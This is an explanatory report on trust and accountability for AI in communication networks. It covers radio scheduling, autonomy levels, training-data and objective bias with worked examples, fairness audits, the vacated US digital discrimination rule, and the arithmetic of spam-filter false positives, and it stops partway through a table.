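# Trust and accountability in AI-driven communication networks: bias, explanation and responsibility for errors

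## What does AI decide in a communication network, and when is trust in it justified?

A communication network carries calls, messages and data between people and machines. Operators, such as Verizon and T-Mobile in the United States or China Mobile, run these networks and sell service on them. They buy most of their equipment, and increasingly the AI models inside it, from vendors such as Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei. Standards bodies write the technical specifications that let one company's phone work with another company's antenna. 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards organisations, does this for mobile networks, while TM Forum, an industry association, covers the systems operators use to manage them. Regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission in the United States and Ofcom in Britain, are public authorities that set operators' duties towards their customers and can penalise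 breaches. Most of those duties predate AI, though India has draft guidelines on the use of AI in telecommunications.

An AI component is a learned model that makes or recommends a decision somewhere in a network or in a service the network carries. Much network automation involves no AI. For example, an engineer can write a rule that moves phones to a neighbouring cell whenever the current one is 80% full, and software can apply it for years without learning anything. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) distinguishes automation, which relies on predefined rules, from autonomy, in which systems make their own decisions. Company announcements often blur the two. The difference matters for trust because engineers can read a written rule but have to test a learned model from outside to see how it behaves.

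### One call, end to end

Take a call from a passenger on a moving bus to a relative abroad who speaks another language.

The phone first has to reach the radio access network (RAN), which consists of the antennas, base stations and control software that connect phones to the rest of the network. Each base station serves one or more cells, and all the phones in a cell share the same limited radio capacity. A program called the scheduler divides that capacity into small blocks of time and frequency and reassigns them among the phones every millisecond or less. A companion function, link adaptation, chooses how densely to pack data into each block. Denser packing carries more data but fails if the signal isn't clean enough. Schedulers have traditionally followed rules for both choices. Ericsson (2026) described a replacement, then in large trials on T-Mobile's live traffic, in which a neural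 network predicts how radio conditions are about to change. Operators normally give voice priority over other data, so a poor choice here tends to disrupt someone's video stream before it affects the passenger's call.

As a caller rides a bus, the signal from one cell fades and the signal from another grows. The phone measures both and reports them to the network, which decides when to transfer the connection to the next cell. This transfer is called a handover, and if it comes too early or too late, the sound cuts out or the call drops. In open radio networks, operators can install control programs called xApps and rApps that influence handovers. xApps act within ten milliseconds to one second and can steer individual phones. rApps work more slowly and typically adjust thresholds, antenna angles or the balance of load across many cells, so a single rApp can indirectly affect thousands of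 handovers.

The call then enters the core, the central systems that check the subscriber's identity, set up the connection and find a route to the relative's operator. A filter at either operator may score the call as likely spam or fraud, then label, divert or block it before the relative's phone rings. If the callers use live translation, further models convert what each says into speech in the other's language. If equipment along the route fails, fault-management software may trace the cause and reroute traffic before an engineer has looked at the alarm.

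| Decision | Timescale | Who it affects | Can that person notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing radio capacity | A millisecond or less | Everyone using the cell | Slow data or choppy sound, with no way to tell the scheduler from a weak signal |
| Handover of one phone | Milliseconds to about a second | A person on the move | A gap or a dropped call, but not its cause |
| Retuning cells, antenna angles and power saving | Seconds to hours | Everyone in the area | Better or worse coverage, rarely linked to any one change |
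| Filtering a call or message | Before the phone rings or the message arrives | The sender and the recipient | The recipient of a silently blocked call notices nothing; the caller may notice only that nobody answers |
| Translating speech | Seconds, during the conversation | Both speakers | Both hear the translation, but neither may know enough of the other language to check it |
| Diagnosing and repairing a fault | Minutes to hours | Everyone the equipment serves | The outage, but not how the software ranked or handled it |

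Speed also limits what a supervising engineer can do. In its white paper *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (2026), Ericsson says that requiring human approval before an AI agent takes a dangerous action can help, but is impractical where the system acts faster than people can perceive and react. Ericsson suggests fixed algorithmic limits for such cases. A scheduler that decides a thousand times a second is clearly too fast for human approval, so people can supervise it only by setting its limits beforehand and studying its results afterwards.

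### What operators run in 2026, and what waits for 6G

Operators have gone furthest with AI in the radio network. T-Mobile's software adjusted capacity more than 11,000 times across 12 cities during the 2026 World Cup, according to trade reporter Tomás (2026) in *T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience*. During a January storm that left more than a million US customers without power, the company's network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments to keep phones connected, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*.

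Verizon is extending to its national network an Ericsson platform for rApps, programs that detect a condition, choose an action and apply it without waiting for an engineer. The first installations are due before the end of 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Verizon commences roll-out of AI RAN optimisations through Ericsson Intelligent Controller*. In one field deployment that ran unattended around the clock, the companies measured gains of up to 8.9% in download throughput and up to 8% in upload speed, as TeleSemana reported in *Verizon planea desplegar el controlador EIC de Ericsson en su red nacional* (2026). Verizon has also written its own rApp for failed transfers between 4G and 5G, but it serves home-broadband units that connect over the mobile network, so it is not yet evidence about users on the move.

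Other uses are at different stages:

- *Scheduling.* Ericsson and T-Mobile moved the neural-network scheduler into large-scale trials in May 2026 and aimed for commercial release in the third quarter, according to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile fetes AI RAN innovation with Ericsson*. In September Ericsson had around 15 customers with live deployments or trials of AI in the RAN, as Tomás (2026) noted in *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale*.
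- *Power saving.* Ericsson has put a learned agent that switches antennas on and off into a customer's network, after first checking it in a simulator.
- *Fault repair.* China Mobile credits its automated operations centres with cutting the average time to repair faults and resolve complaints by 30%.
- *Filtering.* Ericsson and DNB, a Malaysian 5G network company, announced scam-message detection in March 2026, an item in Telecom Ramblings' *Press Releases for eric* (2026).
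- *Voice.* Ericsson and the South Korean operator LG Uplus agreed in July to explore moving voice AI out of apps and into the network itself, as Ericsson's *Press releases* (2026) record.

Verizon is also moving towards language-model agents that act across several parts of the network, as Blackman (2026) reported in *Where the agentic world kicks in*.

Nearly all the performance figures come from the companies that sell or run the systems, and an "up to" figure is the best result measured, not the typical one. Gains in one network may also not carry over to another. The Australian operator Optus reported live-network gains from Ericsson's AI features, but SK Telecom pointed out that extending such features across equipment from several vendors remains hard (Blackman, 2026, *AI-RAN gets real*).

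In plans for sixth-generation (6G) networks, AI would be part of the control functions from the start, allocating spectrum, routing traffic, managing movement between cells and spotting anomalies. Tahboub, Bodige and Tipping (2026), in *Challenges and Opportunities in the Transition from 5G to 6G Networks*, found the field still largely conceptual, without standardised implementations or large-scale performance evaluations. The AI models they reviewed had run only in simulation. They also list accountability for decisions and unintended bias among the problems that deeper use of AI would bring. Standards work has begun: TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026) mentions specifications from the European body ETSI for 6G "semantic communications", which send the meaning of a message instead of an exact copy. The label "AI-native" does not show which generation a product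 belongs to. Ericsson applies it to the 5G scheduler on trial with T-Mobile, and the Saudi operator STC uses it for a network it hopes to have by 2030, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (17-23 Oct 2026)* (2026).

### The six levels of autonomy

The industry rates how much a network does by itself on a scale from 0 to 5, which TM Forum maintains and which resembles the scale for self-driving cars. The scale divides operational work into five activities: setting the goal (intent), noticing what is happening (awareness), working out why (analysis), choosing what to do (decision), and doing it (execution). The level depends on whether people, the system, or both handle each activity.

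| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1, assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2, partial | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4, high | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

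The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most for accountability, because at Level 4 people no longer share in individual decisions and only help set the goal. 3GPP's own framework, reproduced in iTecSpec's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, is built on the same division between human and system.

*Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) points out that a "Level 4" assessment applies only to one job in one part of a network. NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, earned a Level 4 validation with Ericsson in June 2026 for handling atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades its fixed wireless service. An AI agent predicts the problem, isolates the cause and applies a fix that it can automatically reverse. No person intervenes "in the standard operational flow", but this description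 doesn't specify what happens outside that flow. By June, TM Forum had awarded 40 such validations to 17 operators. The research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed the human reviewer from exceptional cases.

Estimates for whole companies differ widely. TM Forum's March 2026 report placed most operators between Levels 2 and 3, with 21% of survey respondents putting their company at Level 3 or above. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' association, found that more than two thirds were at Level 2 or below, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*. Accenture put 79% at Level 0 or 1, which is incompatible with TM Forum's estimate. Measurement problems may explain part of the disagreement. Fierce Network reported that TM Forum considers its own scoring tool too subjective and is revising it.

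Software may make most of the decisions in a network rated at a low level, because the scale grades operations and maintenance. In every mobile network, including one at level 1, a scheduler allocates capacity without human involvement.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing they rely on. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines both in terms of a "contract", meaning any stated expectation of what a model will do, whether or not it is a legal one. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the model if they believe it will keep the contract and accept being vulnerable to what it does. A person can therefore trust a model that is not trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is.

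On this account, trust is *warranted* only when trustworthiness causes it. This can be tested by making the model better or worse and seeing whether people's trust changes with it. Someone who trusts a diagnostic tool for its polished screen fails the test, because the screen stays the same when the accuracy falls. In a phone network, the result differs between rows of the first table. If an operator installed a worse handover model tonight, subscribers would drop more calls and some would lose confidence. If it installed a worse spam filter that silently blocked legitimate calls, the people who never received them would go on trusting it.

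Jacovi and colleagues reserve "trust" for systems to which people attribute something like intent, and treat the rest as a matter of reliance. Hardly any subscribers have heard of a scheduler, so they are unlikely to attribute intent to it. *Justified trust* in a network is therefore best understood as reliance based on evidence of how the system performs in the conditions where it is used. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) cautions that giving people the means to judge an AI system does not make the system more accurate and can only help them use it better. Too much trust leads to misuse, and too little leads people to neglect a tool that works, though a subscriber who distrusts the scheduler cannot switch it off and can at most change operator.

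Three conditions follow, two of them fairly directly from this account.

Trust is justified only if there is *evidence of performance for the user concerned*. Jacovi and colleagues stress that a contract holds in a particular context, and that a medical model may do well on cases like its training data and poorly on rare ones. A test supports trust only if its cases resemble those in which the person will rely on the model, the resemblance lasts as conditions change, and the score measures what was promised. For example, someone with an old handset at the edge of a rural cell needs evidence of how the model performs under those conditions.

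*Someone must be able to examine the decisions*. Jacovi and colleagues imagine two models that are each right half the time. One guesses at random. The other is usually right on a recognisable group of cases and usually wrong on the rest, so a person who can see the pattern knows when to rely on it. *Transparency* means disclosing that an AI component is at work, what it does, what data it uses and how well it performs. An *explanation* is a narrower account of why a model produced a particular decision, in a form its audience can use. One tool in Ericsson's white paper explains that a model tilts an antenna upwards "when the cell has good signal quality and the cell has high throughput". A radio engineer can check that against experience, but a person whose call has just dropped cannot act on it.

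Finally, *an identified party must answer for errors*. *Accountability* is that party's duty to explain a decision, correct it and bear its consequences, and *redress* is the means by which an affected person gets the error corrected or compensated. The theory of warranted trust helps less here. Jacovi and colleagues note that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer, and the European guidelines they draw on list redress under accountability, but a model could be capable of keeping its contract even if nobody were answerable for it. That capability isn't enough to justify trust, because the subscriber relies on an arrangement of companies as well as on a model. Even a good model makes mistakes, the subscriber usually cannot see them, and the operator and vendor hold nearly all the evidence. If these companies lose nothing when a legitimate call fails to arrive, they have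 little reason to look for the failure.

### Why "the network usually works" falls short

The everyday argument for trusting a network is that calls generally go through, and this is real evidence. Jacovi and colleagues regard results from live use as the most realistic kind, since no test set quite matches real conditions. Ericsson and T-Mobile could fairly point out that their scheduler's gains held up when the trial grew beyond its first few locations.

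But an average can hide differences between users. Suppose a network completes 99 of every 100 calls and all subscribers call equally often. Every subscriber may be losing one call in a hundred, or 99 subscribers in a hundred may have perfect service while the other cannot make a call at all. Similarly, the companies in the scheduler trial reported close to 10% more data carried per unit of spectrum and up to 15% faster downloads than under the older rules, but did not say whether any group of users ended up with slower service.

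A good completion rate is also weak evidence that the AI's decisions were good, because it counts all dropped calls alike, whether the cause was a hill, a crowded cell, a faulty phone or a badly timed handover. The model may have reached its good results through a *shortcut*, a pattern in its training data that gives right answers in tests without reflecting the rule that should govern the decision. Such a model will perform well only while the pattern holds.

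The completion rate does not show who is accountable when a call fails. The call from the bus crossed two operators' networks and may have involved a vendor's scheduler, another company's control program, a spam filter and a translation service. If it never reached the relative, the passenger would naturally complain to their own operator, but the relative's operator may run the filter that blocked it, and the passenger has no contract with that operator.

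## How can a network's AI serve some users worse than others?

A learned model can give some subscribers worse service than others even if no one at the operator or vendor intends it. This usually happens because the training data contains few examples of some of the people the model will serve, or because the objective the developers chose rewards neglecting them. Better data can fix the first problem but not the second, because the objective reflects a choice about how to divide service among users. Spam filters and speech models can also be biased, but bias in the radio network is especially hard for users to notice.

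### A model that learned one diagonal

At the very high radio frequencies that some 5G networks use, a base station has to concentrate its signal into a narrow beam and point it at the receiver. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes specifications for open radio networks, has published a worked example of how a model for choosing the beam can go wrong. Alavirad, Raghothaman and colleagues (2024), in *Principles and Methodologies for AI/ML Testing in Next Generation Networks*, tested an existing open-source model on simulated data. (They work for Dell and for two makers of test equipment, VIAVI and Keysight, and the views are theirs and not the Alliance's.)

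In the simulation, a roadside transmitter serves vehicles on a city street. The transmitter and the receiving vehicle each have 16 antenna elements, which allows up to 256 beam pairs. The model chooses among 61 of these pairs. Its input is a small map that marks the vehicle to be served with +1, the other vehicles with −1 and the road with 0.

The training data had two faults. First, one pair of beams was the right answer in more than half the cases, so a program could be right more than half the time without learning anything, by always picking that pair. Second, the model was supposed to work anywhere in a square area, but most of the receivers in the data lay along one diagonal, leaving the top-left and bottom-right corners poorly covered.

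Developers normally split their data at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. Alavirad and colleagues treat similar proportions in the two parts as the mark of a good split, and for most purposes they are. Here, though, a good split guarantees that the test data have the same empty corners as the training data. A test score is an average, weighted by how often each kind of case turns up in the test:

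score = (share of cases on the diagonal × accuracy there) + (share off the diagonal × accuracy there)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model picks the right beam 90% of the time on the diagonal and 40% of the time off it. If 2% of the test cases lie off the diagonal, the model scores 89% on the test. If live users are then split evenly between the two regions, it is right only 65% of the time. If the test had no cases off the diagonal, the model would score 90% even if it always failed there.

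To test the corners, Alavirad and colleagues mirrored the maps, which moved the receivers to the opposite diagonal. They had no correct answers for the mirrored maps, so they measured entropy instead of accuracy. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads the probability over many. The entropies of the mirrored maps had a different distribution from those of the originals, and Alavirad and colleagues concluded that the model had not properly learned to handle receivers in those areas. The inference is reasonable but limited, because a model can have low entropy and still be wrong, and the check doesn't estimate how many vehicles would have had a weaker signal.

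Agarwal and Nene (2026) take up this example in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, writing that such a model would appear to function perfectly in testing and could then give worse service away from the diagonal. Their claim about testing overstates the original. During training, the model's accuracy on its training data kept rising while its accuracy on held-out data did not improve, a standard sign that it was memorising cases instead of learning a general rule. Ordinary testing therefore showed that the model was poor, but could not show that it might be even poorer for some users than for others.

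### When past investment shapes the data

Real networks also have gaps, partly because of where operators spend money. Agarwal and Nene, citing a 2023 Ericsson white paper, write that operators have historically invested more in some areas than in others, so those areas have better equipment and different patterns of use. A model trained on the resulting data may learn to run networks that "work well only in those regions". The people it serves badly are often rural or on lower incomes.

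The problem may also reinforce itself. People with poor coverage use the network less and generate less data, so the next model has even fewer examples of their conditions. If the operator also plans new masts by measured demand, low usage will look like low need. This loop is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it in a live network.

Collecting more data from the same busy cells doesn't help, and the right mixture isn't obvious. In its 2026 white paper, Ericsson advises developers to check that training data represent the whole range of inputs and that their statistical properties match those of the real world. These aims can conflict. If 3% of connections come from remote rural cells, a dataset that matches the world is 3% rural, and mistakes on those connections add little to the model's overall error. Alavirad and colleagues would ideally have all outcomes in even proportions,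 which means removing some common cases and deliberately collecting rare ones. They also list cost-sensitive learning, in which a mistake on a rare case counts for more during training, and fairness regularisation, which typically adds a penalty when results differ between groups.

A sensible compromise is to over-represent rare conditions in training, then report test results for each condition separately. Engineers can still compute an overall score from the separate results, but not the other way around.

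### Two users, one channel

The other source of bias is the objective the AI is given, and it would remain even if the data were perfect. A scheduler has to divide limited capacity, and someone has to specify what counts as a good division.

Suppose two users share one channel. When alone on the channel, the stronger user, close to the antenna, gets 10 Mbit/s, and the weaker user, at the edge of the cell, gets 1 Mbit/s. If the scheduler gives the stronger user a fraction *t* of the time and the weaker user the rest, their rates are 10*t* and 1 − *t* Mbit/s.

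The total rate is then 1 + 9*t*, which is highest when the stronger user gets all the time. Equal time means *t* = 1/2. Equal rates require 10*t* = 1 − *t*, so *t* = 1/11, and the weaker user occupies the channel 91% of the time.

Engineers often measure how even an allocation is with Jain's fairness index, (Σx)²/(nΣx²), where each x is one user's rate and n is the number of users. The index is 1 when every user gets the same rate and 1/n when one user gets everything.

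| Objective | Stronger user | Weaker user | Total | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum total rate | 10 Mbit/s | 0 | 10 Mbit/s | 10² / (2 × 100) = 0.5 |
| Equal time | 5 Mbit/s | 0.5 Mbit/s | 5.5 Mbit/s | 5.5² / (2 × 25.25) ≈ 0.6 |
| Equal rates | 0.91 Mbit/s | 0.91 Mbit/s | 1.82 Mbit/s | 1 |

Equal rates get a perfect score, but the channel carries 82% less data than it could. The score also depends on which quantity is measured. When the index is applied to each user's share of time instead of their rate, the two results are reversed, so equal time scores 1 and equal rates score about 0.6. The index measures how evenly a quantity is spread but doesn't show which quantity ought to be even. Like an average completion rate, it can also hide poor service to a small group. If one user in a hundred gets nothing and the rest get identical service, the index is 0.99.

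Many schedulers use a compromise called proportional fairness, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the users' rates. The logarithm of a rate falls without limit as the rate approaches zero, so the best allocation always gives every user some service. In this example, the sum is log(10*t*) + log(1 − *t*), which is highest at *t* = 1/2, when both users get equal time. On a real channel, where signals fluctuate, the scheduler can serve each user when that user's signal is better than usual, so both can do better than with fixed half-shares.

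A learned scheduler optimizes whatever objective its developers reward, and a small shift in that objective can be hard to detect from outside. If the two users go from equal time to 56% for the stronger and 44% for the weaker, the total rises from 5.5 to 6.04 Mbit/s, or almost 10%, while the weaker user's rate falls by 12%. The gain in the Ericsson and T-Mobile trial was about this size. There is no sign that it lowered anyone's rate, and better prediction of radio conditions can raise everyone's rate at once, but the overall gain would be the same in either case.

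### When is unequal service unfair?

Unequal service is often good engineering. Each extra 0.1 Mbit/s for the weaker user takes 1 Mbit/s from the stronger one, so equal rates would slow down nearly everyone to help those with the worst signal. Operators also have good reason to put emergency calls ahead of video, and customers on a more expensive plan may have paid for priority. Inequality that lasts a few milliseconds, until the other user's turn, harms nobody.

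Giving the weaker user nothing is harder to defend. About 0.1 Mbit/s is enough for a voice call, and someone whose download slows from 10 to 9 Mbit/s may not notice. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum and using the remaining capacity wherever it carries the most data is therefore easier to justify than either extreme in the table.

The weaker user's 1 Mbit/s may result from a hill or an old handset, but also from the operator's decision to build few masts in that district. In that case, a scheduler that maximises the total rate further disadvantages users there every day because of an old investment decision, even if its training data are perfect. The case for calling the result unfair is strongest when the same people lose day after day, their contract promises the same service as everyone else's, and the operator could have served them better at modest cost. A gap caused only by missing training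 data fits this description well, since nothing about the radio channel makes it necessary.

Users can't judge whether a network treats them fairly if they don't know what it is trying to achieve. Sen, Vasudevan and colleagues at Ericsson argue in *Ascertaining Trustworthiness of AI Systems in Telecommunications* (2024) that an autonomous network must be transparent about the criteria it uses to allocate resources to regions, partly so that business needs do not override society's ethical needs. They also point out that helping one customer can harm others. If a network boosts its signal in response to a complaint about coverage, it uses more power and may exceed the permitted signal level in a densely populated area.

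### What studies of live and simulated networks have found

The evidence that AI components cause unfair service is thin. Agarwal and Nene write that research has "empirically demonstrated the existence of algorithmic bias in network optimization models", and cite Al-Mulla's *The Dark Side of AI in Telecom* (2025). Al-Mulla used thematic analysis, a method that researchers more often apply to interviews, to find patterns in a dataset of throughput, delay and lost packets for high-, medium- and low-priority classes of service. The high-priority class had better throughput, shorter delays and fewer lost packets than the others. Al-Mulla then used these patterns to adjust a resource-scheduling model and reported a 9.6% improvement in fairness, with steadier throughput across the classes and smaller differences in delay.

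This is weak support for the claim. A high-priority class is meant to get better service, so the gap between classes is not evidence of bias. Narrowing it could do harm, for example if the high class carries voice calls and the low class carries software updates. The study also compares kinds of traffic, not groups of people, and its abstract neither defines the fairness measure nor gives the number of observations.

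Unequal service caused by ordinary business decisions is better documented. In *digital discrimination*, a collection of sharply critical posts on the technology site Techdirt, Bode cites a 2022 investigation by the news organisation The Markup into broadband offers in US cities. In Bode's account, large providers charged minority neighbourhoods more than whiter and richer ones for slower service, and AT&T failed to upgrade or repair lines in minority areas of Detroit and Cleveland. None of this involved AI, but a model trained on records from such networks would start from the kind of skewed data that Ericsson described.

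The beam-selection example is still the clearest demonstration of how AI could serve some users worse, but it used simulated vehicles and measured uncertainty rather than lost service. Nobody appears to have published a study of a live network showing that an AI component served an identifiable group of users worse than the rules it replaced. The lack of such a study offers little reassurance, because the companies that could run one have little incentive to publish it. Agarwal and Nene note that operators are often reluctant to disclose AI incidents for commercial and reputational reasons.

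### Auditing by place and handset

A conventional audit for group bias compares a model's results for, say, men and women, or for different ethnic groups. Mobile operators usually cannot do this directly because they hold little demographic data about their subscribers. They do know each phone's model, which cell it is using and what service it receives. Alavirad and colleagues note that the slower controller in an open radio network, which hosts rApps, can monitor each device's performance in detail. An operator could therefore run a useful audit with records it already has.

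To check whether its AI serves some users worse than others, an operator would first choose an outcome that users notice, such as the share of calls that drop or the download speed that the slowest 5% of users get. It would then compare results between rural and urban cells, positions within the cell and handsets of different ages. The most informative comparison is between the AI component and the rules it replaced. If the operator alternates the two in the same cells every hour or day, terrain and old handsets affect both equally, so the AI probably caused any change in the gap between groups.

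Comparing different places is harder. An auditor who adjusts for signal strength can find out whether the model treats people with similar signals alike. But if one district has weaker signals because less was invested there in the past, the adjustment hides a disadvantage that the audit should reveal. It is safer to report the gap both with and without the adjustment.

The operator can look for differences by income or ethnicity by matching cells to census statistics for the areas they cover. This avoids asking subscribers for sensitive information, but it shows only whether poorer areas get worse service, not whether poorer subscribers do. A cell may serve commuters and passing drivers as well as residents, and the matching can't show whose calls are dropping within a mixed area. Collecting demographic data from volunteers would give a more precise answer but intrude more on their privacy.

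Checking documentation is a poor substitute for such measurements. Sen and colleagues built a scanner that uses language models to check an AI system's code and accompanying information against 79 yes-or-no requirements. One requirement is a plot of how the training data are distributed. The beam-selection example would meet it, since the plot existed, but the plot helped only because somebody looked at it and noticed the diagonal.

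In 2023, India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the technical arm of the Department of Telecommunications, issued a voluntary standard for assessing fairness in AI. It has three steps: assess the system's risk of bias, set thresholds for suitable fairness metrics, and test the system against those thresholds. The metrics compare a model's results across groups defined by protected attributes, such as how often each group receives a favourable decision or suffers an error. The standard focuses on supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers, and on data arranged in tables.

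That design suits a model that decides which customers can buy a phone on credit. It fits a scheduler poorly, because a scheduler makes a continuous stream of small allocations rather than favourable or unfavourable decisions, and its data contain no protected attributes. An operator could adapt the method by comparing data rates and dropped calls across areas and handsets, but would have to choose the groups and thresholds itself. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025) consider how to develop this kind of assessment further in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*. They trace bias to flawed algorithms and unintended operational factors as well as training data, and expect the problem to become more pressing as 6G networks rely more on AI.

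An outside body could check a model's fairness without access to its design. Agarwal and Nene favour oversight based on performance and fairness metrics over forcing companies to disclose model designs, which operators and vendors regard as commercially sensitive.

### The US rule on digital discrimination

An audit can reveal a gap, but the law determines whether the operator has to close it. The United States briefly had a rule that judged broadband providers by their effects on different groups.

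The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to adopt rules for equal access to broadband, including rules to prevent discrimination based on income, race, ethnicity, colour, religion or national origin. The act defines equal access as an equal opportunity to subscribe to a service of comparable speed, capacity, delay and general quality in a given area, on comparable terms. In November 2023 the FCC voted three to two to adopt a rule prohibiting policies and practices that were intended to give a protected group worse access (disparate treatment) or that had this effect unintentionally (disparate impact). A company could defend a practice by proving that "genuine issues of technical or economic feasibility" justified it, for instance because no less discriminatory alternative was reasonably achievable.

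The references to speed and delay suggest that the rule could have covered a mobile scheduler whose results differed by race or income, although the legal dispute over the rule was not about AI. The rule would not have protected rural users or owners of old phones as such, because the act lists neither group.

On May 6, 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit vacated the entire rule. It held that Congress had not authorised the FCC to impose liability for unintended effects, reasoning that to "discriminate" ordinarily means to treat people differently on purpose. The Supreme Court has read three older laws, on employment, age discrimination and housing, as covering effects, mainly because they contain phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect", which the 2021 act lacks. The FCC argued that one section of the housing law also lacks such a phrase, yet the Supreme Court applied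 it to effects. The Eighth Circuit answered that the Supreme Court had relied largely on a neighbouring section and on later amendments, and that the 2021 act has no equivalent to either.

The court also found that the FCC had gone too far in covering companies other than broadband providers, such as contractors and firms that maintain network equipment. On that reading, no new rule under the act could cover a vendor whose model caused a disparity, and only the operator could be liable.

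The FCC still has a legal duty to adopt a rule, but it seems not to have issued a replacement by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC's Digital Discrimination Rules Poised for a Narrower Rewrite* (2026) reports that panellists at a July event expected a much narrower rule. Lawyers in the case had already doubted that the present FCC would enforce any version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Discrimination Rules* (2026). The federal government is also retreating from disparate impact more generally, and an April 2025 executive order told agencies to eliminate its use as far as possible.

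Whatever the 2021 act says, the main argument that effects should count is that disadvantage is rarely intended. The FCC itself found "little or no evidence" that intentional discrimination was holding back access to broadband. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge said the ruling left the agency with "a tool that catches almost nothing". On this view, a law confined to deliberate discrimination does not cover most of the disadvantage people experience.

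Opponents reply that nearly every decision about a network affects some groups more than others, because income and ethnicity vary from place to place. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that filed a brief against the rule, warned in *Court Recognizes FCC Is Not a Free-Floating Civil Rights Enforcer* (2026) that the FCC could have micromanaged every deployment or upgrade. FCC chairman Brendan Carr, who voted against the rule in 2023, argued in the FCC's *Carr Applauds Decision Overturning Biden-Era 'Digital Equity Rules'* (2026) that providers would have had to discriminate by race and other characteristics to comply. Nathan Simington, the other dissenter, objected that the feasibility defence was too narrow and would make providers sacrifice profit to the agency's goals.

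The worry about micromanagement is partly justified for decisions about where to lay cable, since an unequal pattern may result from thousands of reasonable decisions about cost. It is less justified for a learned model, which an operator can test against the old rules in the same cells and often retrain without building anything. The case for relying on intent is also weaker for learned models. A developer who overlooked the corners of a map didn't mean to harm the people there, so a rule limited to intent would leave them without a remedy however large the gap became.

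Measuring effects would still be useful under such a rule, because companies rarely write down that they want to discriminate. For complaints about large groups, the FCC had planned to look for intent using a multi-factor test from a 1977 Supreme Court case on housing. That test allows indirect evidence and usually starts with whether a decision affects one group more heavily than another.

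## What happens when an AI filter blocks the wrong call or subscriber?

A spam filter can block a call entirely, while a poorly designed scheduler slows someone's connection. The filter's typical mistake is a false positive, where it flags a legitimate call, message or subscriber as harmful.

Operators have good reason to filter calls. People in the United States received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, about 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Robocalls use a prerecorded or artificial voice, and fraudsters rely on them heavily. But schools also use them to announce closures, and pharmacies use them to tell patients that a prescription is ready. A filter that blocked calls just for being automated would stop these too.

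### How a filter scores a call

Some filtering needs no AI. An operator can check a list of numbers that should never make calls, such as unassigned numbers, and block any call that appears to come from one. A learned model handles the less obvious cases by comparing a new call with past ones.

Voice filters normally have to decide before anyone has spoken, so they judge a call by how the calling number is used. Typical signals are how many calls the number makes and how quickly, how long they last, what share of people answer, and how many complain. A number that places 5,000 calls in an hour, most of them lasting a few seconds, looks like a fraudster's. Text-message filters can also examine the wording, the links and how many near-identical messages the sender has sent.

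Another signal is whether the caller is entitled to the number on the recipient's screen. Under a US system called STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's operator attaches a digital signature to the call. The highest grade, an A-level attestation, means that the operator knows its customer and has verified the customer's link to the number, but a dishonest customer can still receive it. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carry an A-level attestation, and in October 2025 the FCC asked for comment on whether that figure was accurate.

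A call's route can also affect whether it is blocked. Operators often pass calls along the cheapest available chain of companies, so lawful calls travel alongside scam calls. Three US consumer groups argued in EPIC's *Reply Comments in Eighth FNPRM* (2023) that operators further along the chain mislabel or block lawful calls because of this mixing.

The model combines the signals into a score, and the operator, or an analytics company it hires, sets the thresholds. If a call scores above one threshold, the recipient's phone might show "Scam likely", leaving the recipient to decide whether to answer. Above a higher threshold, the operator might block the call without giving the recipient that choice.

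Legitimate callers can easily look suspicious. The FCC's *Call Blocking Tools and Resources* advises callers who want to avoid being blocked to limit the number of calls they place per minute, particularly outside business hours, and not to call the same numbers again within a short time. A school announcing a snow closure at six in the morning has to ignore this advice. If a filter blocks the school for calling quickly, it is using speed as a proxy for fraud, although speed isn't what makes a call fraudulent.

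### Why one flag in six can be wrong

Suppose a filter handles 1 billion calls, of which 5% are spam. It catches 95% of the spam and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate calls. (These numbers are invented.)

- There are 50 million spam calls. The filter flags 47.5 million and misses 2.5 million.
- There are 950 million legitimate calls. The filter flags 9.5 million of them.

The filter therefore flags 57 million calls, of which 9.5 million, or one in six, are legitimate. The share is this high even though the filter wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate calls, because there are 19 times as many legitimate calls as spam calls.

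Overall accuracy hides this. The filter classifies 98.8% of all calls correctly, which sounds excellent until one notices that a filter that never flagged anything would score 95%. Someone who receives a warning needs to know what share of warnings are wrong, and that depends on how common spam is as well as on the filter:

| Share of calls that are spam | Spam flagged | Legitimate calls flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
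|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 million | 9.9 million | 51% |
| 5% | 47.5 million | 9.5 million | 17% |
| 23% | 218.5 million | 7.7 million | 3% |

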